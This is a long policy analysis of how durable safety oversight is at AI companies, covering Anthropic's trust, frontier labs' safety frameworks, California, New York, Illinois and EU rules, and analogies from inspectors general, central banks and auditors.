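If Anthropic broke the trust agreement, outsiders might have no way to get it enforced. Some of the lawyers who described the trust in 2023, quoted in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, explained that the company can enforce the agreement, and so can groups of stockholders who have held enough of its equity for long enough. These are largely the parties the trust is meant to restrain. Ben & Jerry's directors had a similar problem. Anthropic was never a charity and has no agreement like the one that lets California's attorney general take OpenAI to court.

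### Powerless, opaque or unaccountable

The trust has visibly influenced who sits on Anthropic's board, but its influence on the company's decisions is much harder to detect. Kahn notes that trustees advise Anthropic's leaders on major decisions, especially those about AI's risks. They might be consulted on a decision like the one in April 2026 to give the Mythos Preview model only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. But even if the trustees urged restraint in that case, they did not overrule managers who agreed with them. Stronger evidence of the trust's influence would be its directors stopping a launch that managers wanted, or the trust removing a director over safety.

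The criticism that the trust is powerless was strongest in its early years, when it had few directors and the terms for abolishing it were unknown. The trust now has the right to elect a majority of directors, and the founders' apparent veto makes abolition by investors alone unlikely. The complaint about secrecy has lasted longer. On 22 October 2026, days before the filing, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, still described the trust as opaque and its rules as undisclosed, although it also said the trust could block important decisions.

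The trust can better deter interference if outsiders know the rule for ending it, because they can then recognise an attempt and object before it succeeds. Otherwise, they might mistake a change to the trust agreement for a routine legal update, or not hear of it at all.

In *OpenAI and Anthropic Put Prophets Before Profits* (2026), Jesse Fried raises the opposite worry, that such directors are not accountable to investors, though he considers the danger greater at OpenAI. His complaint and the charge that the trust is powerless can both be partly right, since the trust may be independent enough of investors to cost them money but too dependent on the founders to stop a project the founders are determined to pursue.

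Vague standards make it harder to settle which of these is happening. Experts interviewed for ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) thought Anthropic had wide leeway in how to measure its benefit to society. A trustee who thinks a launch is too dangerous has no agreed test to point to, and a manager who disagrees can also claim to be serving humanity.

The choice of trustees therefore matters greatly. Frazier called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Mowshowitz sees the trust as a good governance body but not an AI safety body, and its membership supports that view. The four trustees at the time of the listing had long experience of public health, national security, central banking and physics. Unlike Christiano, a former trustee, none was an AI safety researcher. They could probably recognise a badly run company, but to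 judge whether a particular model was safe, they would have to rely heavily on others, including Anthropic's own staff.

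## Other laboratories' safety frameworks and the laws that now cover them

Anthropic's competitors have also published safety frameworks, which they can rewrite. Until recently, little except reputation held a developer to its own framework. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it. New York and Illinois have similar laws that take effect in January 2027, and the European Union has a code of practice that covers many of the same topics.

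### Who decides and who can amend

| Developer | Who decides on a release | Who appoints them or their advisers | Who handles amendments | Do competitors' models count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The chief executive or a delegate | The same person appoints the advisers | The same person, after hearing the advisers | Yes, on three conditions |
| Google DeepMind | "The appropriate governance function" | Not stated | "Appropriate corporate governance bodies" review them | Yes, when judging the remaining risk |
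| Meta | The chief AI officer or the director of alignment and risk | Not stated | Both of them confirm the new version | No explicit clause |
| Microsoft | Executive officers or their delegates | Not stated | The chief responsible AI officer reviews them | Partly, through a comparison with available tools |

At OpenAI, the advisers are a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff. They serve one-year terms, and the leadership chooses whether to reappoint them, which gives them a reason to be agreeable. The leadership can also decide without them, because the group "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". Under the framework, the board's safety committee can review the leadership's decisions and demand reports, but only the board can reverse a decision. The committee's power to halt releases appears in the agreement with California's attorney general.

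Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers governance in one paragraph and names no person or committee. The newsletter review *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes the new version as an improvement overall, but calls its governance section thin and finds little external accountability. Without knowing who the referee is, outsiders would struggle to notice if Google replaced or overruled them.

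Meta identifies its two decision-makers, but one supervises the other. Meta is also unusually frank in the change log of its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. The first version, from February 2025, prescribed "Stop" for a model at the "critical" level. In April 2026 Meta changed this to "Develop with Mitigations", and at the level below, it changed "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations".

Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) presented the new version of its safety framework as "more rigorous". It is more rigorous in one respect, because a model used to reach the upper risk levels only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, and now it is generally enough that it would "substantially contribute" to one. More models will therefore trigger the rules, but Meta is now meant to proceed once its safeguards work.

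In its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), Microsoft still promises that if it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently mitigate, "we will pause development and deployment" until it can. Unlike the promises that Anthropic retained in 2026, this one doesn't depend on what competitors do. But Microsoft's own executives judge whether the mitigation is sufficient.

xAI, which makes the Grok models, replaced its framework within six months. xAI (2025) said in December that it would "continuously review and adjust" the text, and xAI (2026) published a new version in June. The new one sorts the behaviours it tests for into potential for abuse, worrying tendencies such as deceiving users, and capabilities that have both harmful and legitimate uses.

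### Standards written when they are needed

A developer can also keep control of a rule by leaving part of it unspecified. Google DeepMind says it may wait until a model reaches the relevant threshold to choose specific safeguards, because it can't always predict what will be appropriate.

OpenAI left a similar gap at its highest risk level, "Critical". Under the 2025 text, it must halt development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI hadn't yet written that standard, so it would set its own conditions for resuming development.

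The rule became relevant in 2026. In August, OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training, while it strengthened its safeguards and prepared a new version of the framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). On 1 September, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra as Critical for cybersecurity in its *Path to Astra*. GPT-6 Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach that level, and the company released it two days later with additional safeguards.

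OpenAI did slow down, and the framework may have been part of the reason. The attack on Hugging Face was also a reason, and it would have given OpenAI cause to pause even without a written rule.

### When a competitor moves first

OpenAI's framework allows it to lower its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer". When OpenAI added this clause in April 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that the revised framework had divided safety experts, some of whom praised OpenAI for publishing it at all.

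Google DeepMind has a looser test for misuse. When it judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it may consider what other public models can do and how well their developers safeguard them. It argues that if those models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low". It can also judge its security against theft acceptable if it matches what other developers apply to similar models. It does not promise to disclose when it relies on either argument.

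Microsoft considers how much a model would add to the tools already available, including models that anyone can download. Meta has no such clause. Several of its tests instead compare the danger with that in a world without frontier AI, so a competitor's reckless release would not change the baseline.

The reasoning behind these clauses is sound for a single release. If attackers can already download an equally capable model, withholding another one protects few people and deprives everyone else of it.

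This reasoning becomes a problem when several developers use it. Suppose, with invented scores, that careful developers protect their models at 8 out of 10 and a careless one releases a similar model at 3. Each careful developer could drop to 4 under OpenAI's clause, or to 3 under a test that counts only the risk a release adds. Each release would add little risk by itself, but the careless developer would have set the standard for all of them. If it later fixed or withdrew its model, the others could cite one another's lowered protections as the reason to keep their own low.

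OpenAI's version at least gives outsiders something to check. They would learn of any relaxation from the public announcement, and the promise to remain safer than the careless developer limits how far OpenAI can relax its safeguards.

### Google's nine-day ethics council

Google once tried an outside advisory body on the ethics of AI, the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, which it announced on 26 March 2019. Its eight members came from universities, business and public life. They were to meet four times that year and had no power to block anything.

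More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her statements on transgender people and immigration. Critics also objected to the head of a drone company. Another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, withdrew. Google ended the council on 4 April, before its first meeting, saying it could not work as intended in the current environment.

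Google created the council by announcement and dissolved it the same way, before it could give any unwelcome advice. The dissolution was therefore not retaliation for a ruling, but it shows how little an advisory body can do to defend itself. Google's employees directed their anger at the council, as OpenAI's had at its board in 2023, which made dissolving the council easier for Google than keeping it.

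### What SB 53 makes harder

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill, SB 1047 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than a set amount of computing power. The law defines a catastrophe as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage.

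California's SB-53 requires a large developer to publish a safety framework, follow it and review it at least once a year. The developer must also publish a report on each new frontier model before or at release. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The office also receives summaries, normally every three months, of the risks from models used inside the company, according to Wilson Sonsini's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025).

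The developer can make a material change to its framework without anyone's permission, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The attorney general can sue a developer that breaks its framework or fails to meet one of these duties, for up to $1 million per violation.

SB 53 therefore makes overriding a framework riskier than rewriting it. A developer that releases a model in breach of its own threshold breaks the law, but one that first raises the threshold only has to explain the change within 30 days. Unlike the notice rule for US inspectors general, SB 53 requires no advance warning, so Californians may not learn of a change until 30 days after it takes effect.

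The justification still constrains developers somewhat, because the law forbids materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risks. A company that moved a threshold to meet a launch date would risk breaking the law if it attributed the change to new research.

Proving this would probably take evidence from inside the company. SB 53 protects employees who work on these risks from retaliation if they report serious dangers or violations, and it requires large developers to offer an anonymous internal reporting channel. Meta's 2026 framework describes such a channel, with regular updates for whoever files a report.

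### What New York, Illinois and Europe add

New York's RAISE Act largely follows California's SB 53, but it requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, rather than California's usual 15 days. Large developers must register with the state, and registration has opened, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee them and can write regulations. A developer could not amend those regulations the way it can amend its own framework.

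The law is milder than the bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025. That bill would have prohibited releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the prohibition and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million.

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits begin in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor can ask for records that readers of the published framework don't see. How hard the auditor presses may depend on who chooses and pays for the audit, because a developer that can hire a different firm the next year can still revoke its auditor's authority.

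The European Union's code of practice limits how far developers can weaken their safety frameworks, as well as setting a procedure for changing them. Developers that sign its safety chapter must keep their frameworks at least "state of the art", record how and why they changed them, and give the European Commission's AI Office each update within five business days. Signing is voluntary, but the code helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft signed the code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused.

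These rules have already affected the frameworks. In its change log, Microsoft attributes its February 2026 revision to the European code and the California and New York laws, and it now promises to publish material revisions within 30 days. Meta now reviews its framework whenever it has reasonable grounds to think the framework's adequacy has been "materially undermined", which is close to the code's wording.

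Compliance is a modest standard, though. METR (2025) based a template framework mainly on the European code and partly on SB 53, but warned that it did not believe the template reduced risks to acceptable levels.

### A threshold weakened a week before launch

Suppose that in 2028 a developer with $40 billion in annual revenue has a new model that is about to cross the developer's own threshold for helping with cyberattacks. On 1 March the developer raises the threshold, and on 8 March it releases the model everywhere without the extra safeguards that the old threshold required.

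| Law | What the developer owes | Who can act | Largest fine | Share of annual revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A report on the model by 8 March; the new framework and its justification by 31 March | The state attorney general | $1 million per violation | 0.0025% |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same disclosures | The state attorney general | $1 million, or $3 million for a later violation | 0.0025% or 0.0075% |
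| EU code and AI Act | The new framework and the reasons for it to the AI Office by 8 March | The European Commission | 3% of worldwide revenue | 3%, or $1.2 billion |

In California and New York, a developer that meets these deadlines and gives honest reasons has probably not broken the law. The public might not see the justification until 23 days after the launch. If the developer never published it, the attorney general could sue from 1 April, and the maximum fine for that violation would be $1 million, or about 13 minutes of revenue. It would take 400 such fines to reach 1% of the year's revenue.

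Illinois's auditor might examine the change later in the year. A critical audit could embarrass the company and give a regulator useful evidence, but it would come too late to affect the launch.

The European Commission has the best chance of acting early, because it receives the notice by the day of release. It could argue that the weakened framework no longer meets the required standard, even if the developer disclosed everything. It can demand information, order the developer to reduce the risk and, in a serious case, restrict the model's sale in Europe. An investigation would probably still take months, but the possible fine is 1,200 times California's.

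### Two frameworks at one company

SB 53 holds a developer to whichever document it publishes as its legal framework. In May, OpenAI (2026) announced a separate document for this purpose and said that its older Preparedness Framework would remain the basis of its approach, including practices that go beyond what the law requires.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes its most dangerous level of cyber capability in almost the same words as the Preparedness Framework, but omits the instruction to halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. It says that OpenAI will not deploy a model whose remaining risk is too high. OpenAI could therefore delete that instruction from the Preparedness Framework without changing its legal framework.

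The legal document is broader in other respects. It covers harmful manipulation, which OpenAI dropped from the Preparedness Framework in 2025, and it uses California's threshold of about 50 deaths. The voluntary document covers harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

A company can reasonably keep a voluntary safety policy separate from its legal framework, because if every promise exposed it to fines, its lawyers would advise it to promise less. The ban on misleading statements still applies to the voluntary policy, so OpenAI could not safely claim to follow its Preparedness Framework while ignoring it. But OpenAI can withdraw the most demanding promises without the disclosure that SB 53 requires for its legal framework.

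### Enforcement and federal preemption

An early accusation under SB 53 depended on how a company's safety framework was worded. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without the safeguards against misalignment that its Preparedness Framework required. OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only to models that could also act autonomously over long periods.

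The text supports either reading, because it lists the safeguards without that condition but mentions long-range autonomy when explaining the danger. The dispute led to no publicly known penalty. An attorney general suing over such a clause would have to show that the developer broke a rule it had written itself and could interpret in its own favor.

Congress could also preempt, or override, the state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation from Trump's tax bill. That December Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order could not repeal those laws by itself.

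By early December 2026, the main proposals in Congress had shifted toward federal regulation. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three bills that would create a federal regulator and let the government block dangerous models, while leaving stronger state laws in force. None had become law. If one did, a developer could still rewrite its framework before a launch, but the government could stop the launch.

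## How the cases compare and how far they apply to AI laboratories

The table compares 12 referees. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a document, so its row lists its author and who can amend it.

| Referee | Appointed by | Removable by | Legal protection | Outside enforcer | Override visible? | Main override cost | What was tried | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US inspectors general, large departments | President, with Senate consent | President | 30 days' notice with reasons | Courts, which reinstated nobody | Yes | Criticism in Congress | Dismissal by email, 2025 | Out of office |
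| Senate parliamentarian | Majority leader | Majority leader | None | None | Usually | Later retaliation, a split majority | Overrides, bypasses, demands for dismissal | In office in August 2026 |
| Turkey's central bank governor | President | President | Little after 2018 | None that stopped a dismissal | Yes | Falling currency, inflation | Repeated dismissals | Governors out; policy reversed in 2023 |
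| Argentina's central bank governor | President | President, after consulting Congress | For-cause protection | Courts | Yes | Lawsuits | Dismissal by decree, 2010 | Out within a month |
| Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook | President, with Senate consent | President | For-cause protection | Supreme Court | Yes | Market turmoil, lawsuits | Dismissal letter, 2025 | In office in November 2026; second attempt under way |
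| Federal Trade Commission members | President, with Senate consent | President | For-cause protection until 2026 | Supreme Court, which backed the president | Yes | Lawsuits | Dismissals, 2025 | Out; protection struck down |
| Ben & Jerry's independent directors | Each other | Owner, at their own request | Contract | Courts, with a limited right to sue | Partly | Lawsuits, publicity | Sale of a business, new eligibility rules | All gone by January 2026 |
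| OpenAI's 2023 board | Its own members | Nobody, lawfully | Nonprofit control | None that intervened | Yes | Little, since staff opposed the board | Threat of mass resignation | Three of the four who fired Altman left |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Nonprofit's board | Nonprofit's board | Agreement with California | State attorney general | Rarely | Lawsuit, resignations | Nothing known | Two formal requests for delay, no reported pushback |
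| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Anthropic | Board, after consulting the trust | None | None | Yes, once published | Criticism from staff and public | Eight revisions | General promise to pause gone |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Its own trustees | Unclear, probably not without the founders | Charter and unpublished agreement | The company and some shareholders | Partly | Reputation | Nothing known | Elects four of seven directors |
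| Google's ethics council | Google | Google | None | None | Yes | Slight | Dissolution, 2019 | Never met |

### Testing the obvious explanations

Investors seem to have helped protect the Federal Reserve, but they did not protect Turkey's central bank. Fear of market turmoil influenced some of the Supreme Court justices who kept Cook in office, whereas in Turkey no court intervened and Erdoğan accepted the losses. The threat of market losses may therefore protect a referee best when someone other than the overseen party can act on it.

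Legal protection also has a mixed record. It helps most when an unlawful dismissal would deprive the referee of years in office, as it would for Fed governor Lisa Cook, rather than 30 days, as it did for the inspectors general. In Argentina it only delayed the central bank governor's removal, and the US Federal Trade Commission's members lost their protection entirely, even though its wording was stricter than the Fed's.

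The parliamentarian kept her job without any legal protection, probably because firing her would not have produced the missing votes. Her predecessor Robert Dove lost his job in 2001, when his advice hindered a tax bill that his party's leaders wanted to pass. A laboratory's safety committee would often be in a position closer to Dove's. If a model is finished and customers are waiting, the committee may be the only obstacle to the launch, and the company could go ahead by removing it.

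On paper, the boards of OpenAI and Ben & Jerry's were the hardest to dismiss, but both lost their disputes. OpenAI's board did not control the staff it depended on, and Ben & Jerry's board did not control the Israeli business it depended on.

A referee can also penalize the overseen party by resigning, but only once. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) describes a case at Axon, the maker of Tasers. In 2022 the company announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting its AI ethics board. Nine of the board's 11 members resigned publicly, which effectively ended the board after three years. Axon later set up a new council to advise on a limited number of products.

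### How laboratories differ from governments

Stephenson (2003), in *When the Devil Turns …*, argues that parties in a democracy tolerate independent courts because they expect to lose power at some point. Competing parties that dislike risk accept a court's limits because the same court will restrain their opponents. Argentina's Peronists behaved much like this. According to *Judicial Reform in Argentina in the 1990s*, they wrote a stronger judiciary into the constitution in 1994 but put the changes into effect only once they expected to lose power.

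Safety referees should be less durable at AI laboratories than where rivals alternate in power, because the people who run a laboratory do not take turns with their opponents. Lichtenberg reports that each Anthropic founder could give away 98% of their shares and still keep a say over the controlling vote. The company will stagger its directors' terms only after the founders' special share is gone, which resembles the Peronists' timing.

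*Judges and Politicians*, a chapter on the origins of judicial independence, offers a competing theory. It argues that political competition makes courts less independent in countries between democracy and dictatorship, because weak leaders need obedient courts more than strong ones do. If companies are similar, founders with secure control might tolerate a referee that a chief executive fighting to keep the job would not.

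Secrecy also makes these referees less durable, because nobody can object to an override they never hear about. Reporters usually learn the Senate parliamentarian's advice quickly, but a laboratory can keep its committee's rulings private. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that "it's really hard to know how well a company is governed" when it has to publish so little. One advantage of privacy is that managers can give way without embarrassment, as senators do when they quietly redraft a bill.

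Staff could make a safety referee's authority more or less durable. They can discourage a company from overriding the referee by threatening to resign, but OpenAI's staff used that threat against the board. Their leverage may also shrink. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's core business plan as using AI to improve AI, and if that reduces the need for researchers, the company would lose less when they resign.

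Investors have less influence over a laboratory's referee than they would at an ordinary company. Anthropic's public shareholders can sell their shares but cannot outvote the founders. Because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, its directors also have legal room to put other interests ahead of the share price. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told ABC News that Elon Musk's high offer for Twitter would have obliged its directors to sell even if they had thought him unfit to own it. A public benefit corporation, he said, could have been required to consider more than the price. These arrangements make a referee safer from investors but do not protect it from managers.

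Competition probably weakens referees, though governments do not usually dismiss central bankers for fear of losing customers to a rival state. Sarah Kreps, a technology policy professor at Cornell, asked in the same article whether AI companies would rethink their guardrails as Chinese models with fewer restrictions became available. Anthropic wants to slow development, but Mowshowitz notes that it will not do most of this alone.

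One possible answer is for several laboratories to share a referee. Schuett and colleagues point out that an external ethics board could contract with more than one company. Each company would then have some reason to keep the referee, because the referee would also restrain the others. The arrangement would be fragile if an important competitor stayed out.

The stakes can also rise much faster at a laboratory than in most public offices. Anthropic's revenue grew by about 45% in the third quarter of 2026, by Mowshowitz's figures. In the simple override model, the longest delay a referee can sustain is proportional to the inverse square root of the stakes. If revenue is a rough measure of the stakes and the override cost does not change, that quarter's growth would shorten the delay by about 17%, since 1/√1.45 is about 0.83. A year of growth at that rate would shorten it by more than half.

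The comparison favours laboratories in one respect, because a company, unlike a government, has a higher authority that can hold it to its promises. California's attorney general, for example, can do this with OpenAI.

### The limits of a dozen cases

Eight of the 12 referees lost their posts, their legal protection or a central rule. That share can't be used to estimate how often revocable referees fail, because most of these cases became well known through a fight. The central bank data also include quiet years, and many of the banks they cover had no political change of governor.

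It is also hard to tell how durable the surviving referees are. Perhaps nobody has yet had a strong reason to challenge OpenAI's committee or Anthropic's trust, and either may have given way in private.

Research on company auditors offers a much larger sample. A US public company chooses, pays and can dismiss its auditor. Under Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, many auditors must also judge their client's internal controls, the checks meant to keep its accounts accurate. If they find a material weakness, they must issue an adverse opinion.

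Companies that receive adverse opinions are more likely to dismiss their auditors, according to *Auditor Realignments Accompanying Implementation of SOX 404 ICFR Reporting Requirements*. The association held throughout the four years studied. But these companies were more likely than others to move to a better auditor, judging by membership of the four largest firms and specialisation in the client's industry. Many of the dismissals seem to have been part of an effort to improve the accounts.

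Other research found companies choosing auditors to get a favourable opinion, a practice called opinion shopping. The American Accounting Association describes a study of 11,846 annual observations of companies from 2005 to 2011. Of the companies that switched auditors late in their financial year, 54% moved to a mid-sized or smaller firm, compared with 33% of those that switched early. The association also summarises separate research that linked opinion shopping to more misstatements in later accounts.

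Wilkins, one of the researchers, noted in Accounting Today's *Increased Audit Competition Leads to Opinion Shopping* that a company can also shop for a favorable opinion by keeping an auditor that is likely to be lenient. No dismissal then appears in the record. Wilkins and colleagues inferred that companies would receive more adverse opinions if none of them shopped. They also found more shopping where auditors competed harder for clients. AI companies that can choose among several outside evaluators or auditors may face the same temptation.

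The timing of an auditor's dismissal can be more informative than the company's stated reason. Mendoza College of Business' *Investors* describes a study by Jeffrey Burks and Jennifer Sustersic Stevens, who found companies' explanations opaque. When a company dismissed its auditor after the middle of its financial year, its odds of having to correct its accounts doubled over the next two years. The comparable warning sign at an AI laboratory would be a change of referee or rule shortly before a launch.

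An individual auditor can face pressure even if the company keeps the same firm. Accounting Today's *Firms remove partners who fault clients' internal controls* reports a 2023 study which found that audit firms were more likely to reassign partners who had signed adverse opinions. Thomson Reuters' *Study finds negative impact on audit partners* adds that the consequences were greatest when the opinion was likely to be more subjective and the client was more important. A laboratory's safety referee usually faces both conditions, because it judges uncertain dangers and has only one client.

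Chen, Peng and colleagues (2016), in *Do Audit Clients Successfully Engage in Opinion Shopping?*, studied a related method in China, where a company may press its audit firm to replace the partner in charge. A laboratory could similarly ask an outside evaluator for a different lead reviewer, and the evaluator's published name would not change.

Unlike AI safety referees, auditors apply detailed accounting standards, and investors can sue over false accounts. If companies can still shop for opinions under those conditions, doing so should be easier where standards are vague and rulings are private. But the research also gives reason not to treat every dismissal as retaliation.

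### How much protection is worth having

Any rule that protects a good referee also protects a mistaken one. Suppose that managers want to dismiss a referee over a ruling. Let p be the chance that the referee is wrong, M the harm from keeping a mistaken referee, and G the harm from losing a correct one. Protection is worthwhile if

(1 − p) × G > p × M.

If losing a correct referee would do as much harm as keeping a mistaken one, protecting the referee is worthwhile only if it is right in more than half of disputes. If losing a correct referee would do ten times as much harm, protection is worthwhile if the referee is right in more than about 9% of disputes (1/11).

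This makes a strong case for protecting referees who deal with catastrophic risks, but the case depends on M being fairly small. Anthropic justified dropping its unilateral pause by arguing, in effect, that M could be large, because a careful developer that stopped needlessly might leave the field to careless ones. People who disagree about the size of M will also disagree about how secure a safety referee should be.

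### Who appoints the referee, and for how long

Outside appointment helped the Bundesbank. Research on central banks suggests that, without some outside check, governments respond to stronger job protection for governors by choosing more loyal ones. For a laboratory's ethics board, Schuett and colleagues favour having a special committee choose the first members and letting the board fill later vacancies itself.

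Letting the board appoint its own members would keep managers from packing it, but the board's views could drift from everyone else's, and the company would have no lawful way to correct a poor choice.

Outside appointment can also have the side effect of helping management check the appointer. Because Anthropic's trust elects most of the directors, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and does not require it to have an independent nominating committee. KSL reports that Anthropic uses this exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on its nominating committee, which can send one of the trust's choices to an employee vote.

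Staggered terms slow down a takeover. Suppose a nine-member safety committee has three-year terms, with three seats up each year. Managers who could choose every new member would still need two rounds of appointments to gain a majority, which would take longer than most launch disputes last. The effect may be weaker in practice, because members often leave early, as they do at the Federal Reserve. Staggering also keeps a bad committee in place longer. Most large US companies now elect all their directors annually, which makes the directors more responsive to shareholders.

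### Cause, notice and a remedy

Schuett and colleagues would let a company remove an ethics board member only by a special majority and for a special reason, such as breaking the board's code of conduct. A member's substantive decisions should never be grounds for removal. They contrast this with internal boards, which senior managers or directors can disband whenever they like.

Cook's case supports for-cause protection, provided a court can keep the referee in office during the dispute. The inspectors general cases show that requiring notice achieves little without such a remedy. A laboratory's contract could keep the referee's ruling in force until the case is over. It could also let the referee sue in its own name, which would avoid the problem that defeated Ben & Jerry's directors. Even then, Schuett and colleagues note, the worst legal consequence for a company that ignores its ethics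 board is liability for breach of contract. A rich company might decide to ignore the board and pay the damages.

The cost is that a poor or partisan referee becomes hard to remove, as critics of Poland's central bank governor complain.

Restricting the choice of successor may be a less demanding form of protection. In the auditor research, many companies that dismissed an auditor who had criticized them hired a better one. The research on central banks also suggests that the choice of successor matters more than the dismissal. A rule could therefore allow dismissal but require an equally qualified replacement from outside management. US law now does this for acting inspectors general by limiting the pool to the inspector general community. The danger is that a small profession ends up choosing its own members.

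### Overrides and amendments

Some companies might accept a referee only if they can override it. Schuett and colleagues suggest that a company's directors could override its ethics board by at least as large a majority as the ethics board's own. If an 11-member ethics board blocked a launch by seven votes to four (64%), a seven-member board of directors would need five votes to go ahead (71%). If the ethics board were unanimous, all seven directors would have to agree. This rule gives the ethics board a reason to seek consensus, but it offers little protection if managers control the directors.

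Schuett and colleagues found only one AI company ethics board with binding powers, Meta's Oversight Board, which can overturn Meta's decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram. Meta loses little by restoring a single post, so the board's power over posts is weak evidence that a company would give up control over a major launch.

Requiring outside consent would make it harder to rewrite the rules, though at the Bundesbank it only delayed changes. If Anthropic needed its trust's agreement to weaken its safety policy, rather than just having to consult it, the trust would have real influence over such changes. This veto could also keep a bad rule in place, such as a threshold that nobody can measure, and might encourage the company to write vaguer rules from the start.

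A waiting period would address amendments made just before a launch. A safety rule has to be hard to change only until the launch decision has passed, just as Persson and Tabellini's monetary institution has to last only as long as existing wage contracts. If a weaker threshold took effect only 90 days after publication, weakening the threshold would not help a developer that wanted to release a model next week.

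No laboratory in these cases has tested such a delay. The president ignored a similar 30-day rule for inspectors general, so the old rule would have to remain enforceable during the wait. A waiting period also keeps faulty rules in place for longer. Letting stricter rules take effect immediately would reduce that problem, but a company could still loosen its rules well in advance.

### Better information for referees and outsiders

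Even a referee that is secure in office can know too little about the organization it oversees. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) proposes a team that reports directly to the board of directors and checks whether the laboratory's risk management works. The team would be separate from the product teams and from the specialists who help them manage risk, and it could receive whistleblower reports.

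Schuett acknowledges that internal audit adds friction, that senior managers can capture it, and that it depends on people who can spot weak practices. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) considers whether to use employees or outside firms, which involves a trade-off between protecting confidential information and keeping the auditors independent. Reporting to the board also gives auditors less independence than it seems to when the chief executive sits on the board.

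Another body could also inspect AI auditors, as the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspects audit firms in the United States. *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* argues that auditors have an incentive to fix the faults inspectors find, and should then issue more adverse opinions. It adds that auditors may not respond this way if they regard the criticism as a difference of professional judgement. An inspector of AI auditors would face that problem more often, because the field has fewer settled standards.

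Publishing every override automatically would make it harder for a company to set a ruling aside quietly. The Pentagon inspector general's reports on overseas wars suggest that a fixed duty to publish can survive pressure. The auditor research suggests that the date and the ruling itself should be public, since a company's explanation may be uninformative. Some details of a model's weaknesses would have to stay secret for a time to keep attackers from using them.

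Managers who must publish every override also have a reason not to ask for a ruling, so the duty to publish would have to cover launches that the referee never reviewed. Publicity can turn staff against the referee, as it did at OpenAI and Google. Publishing the referee's reasons along with the override would at least let employees judge those reasons, which OpenAI's staff could not do in November 2023.
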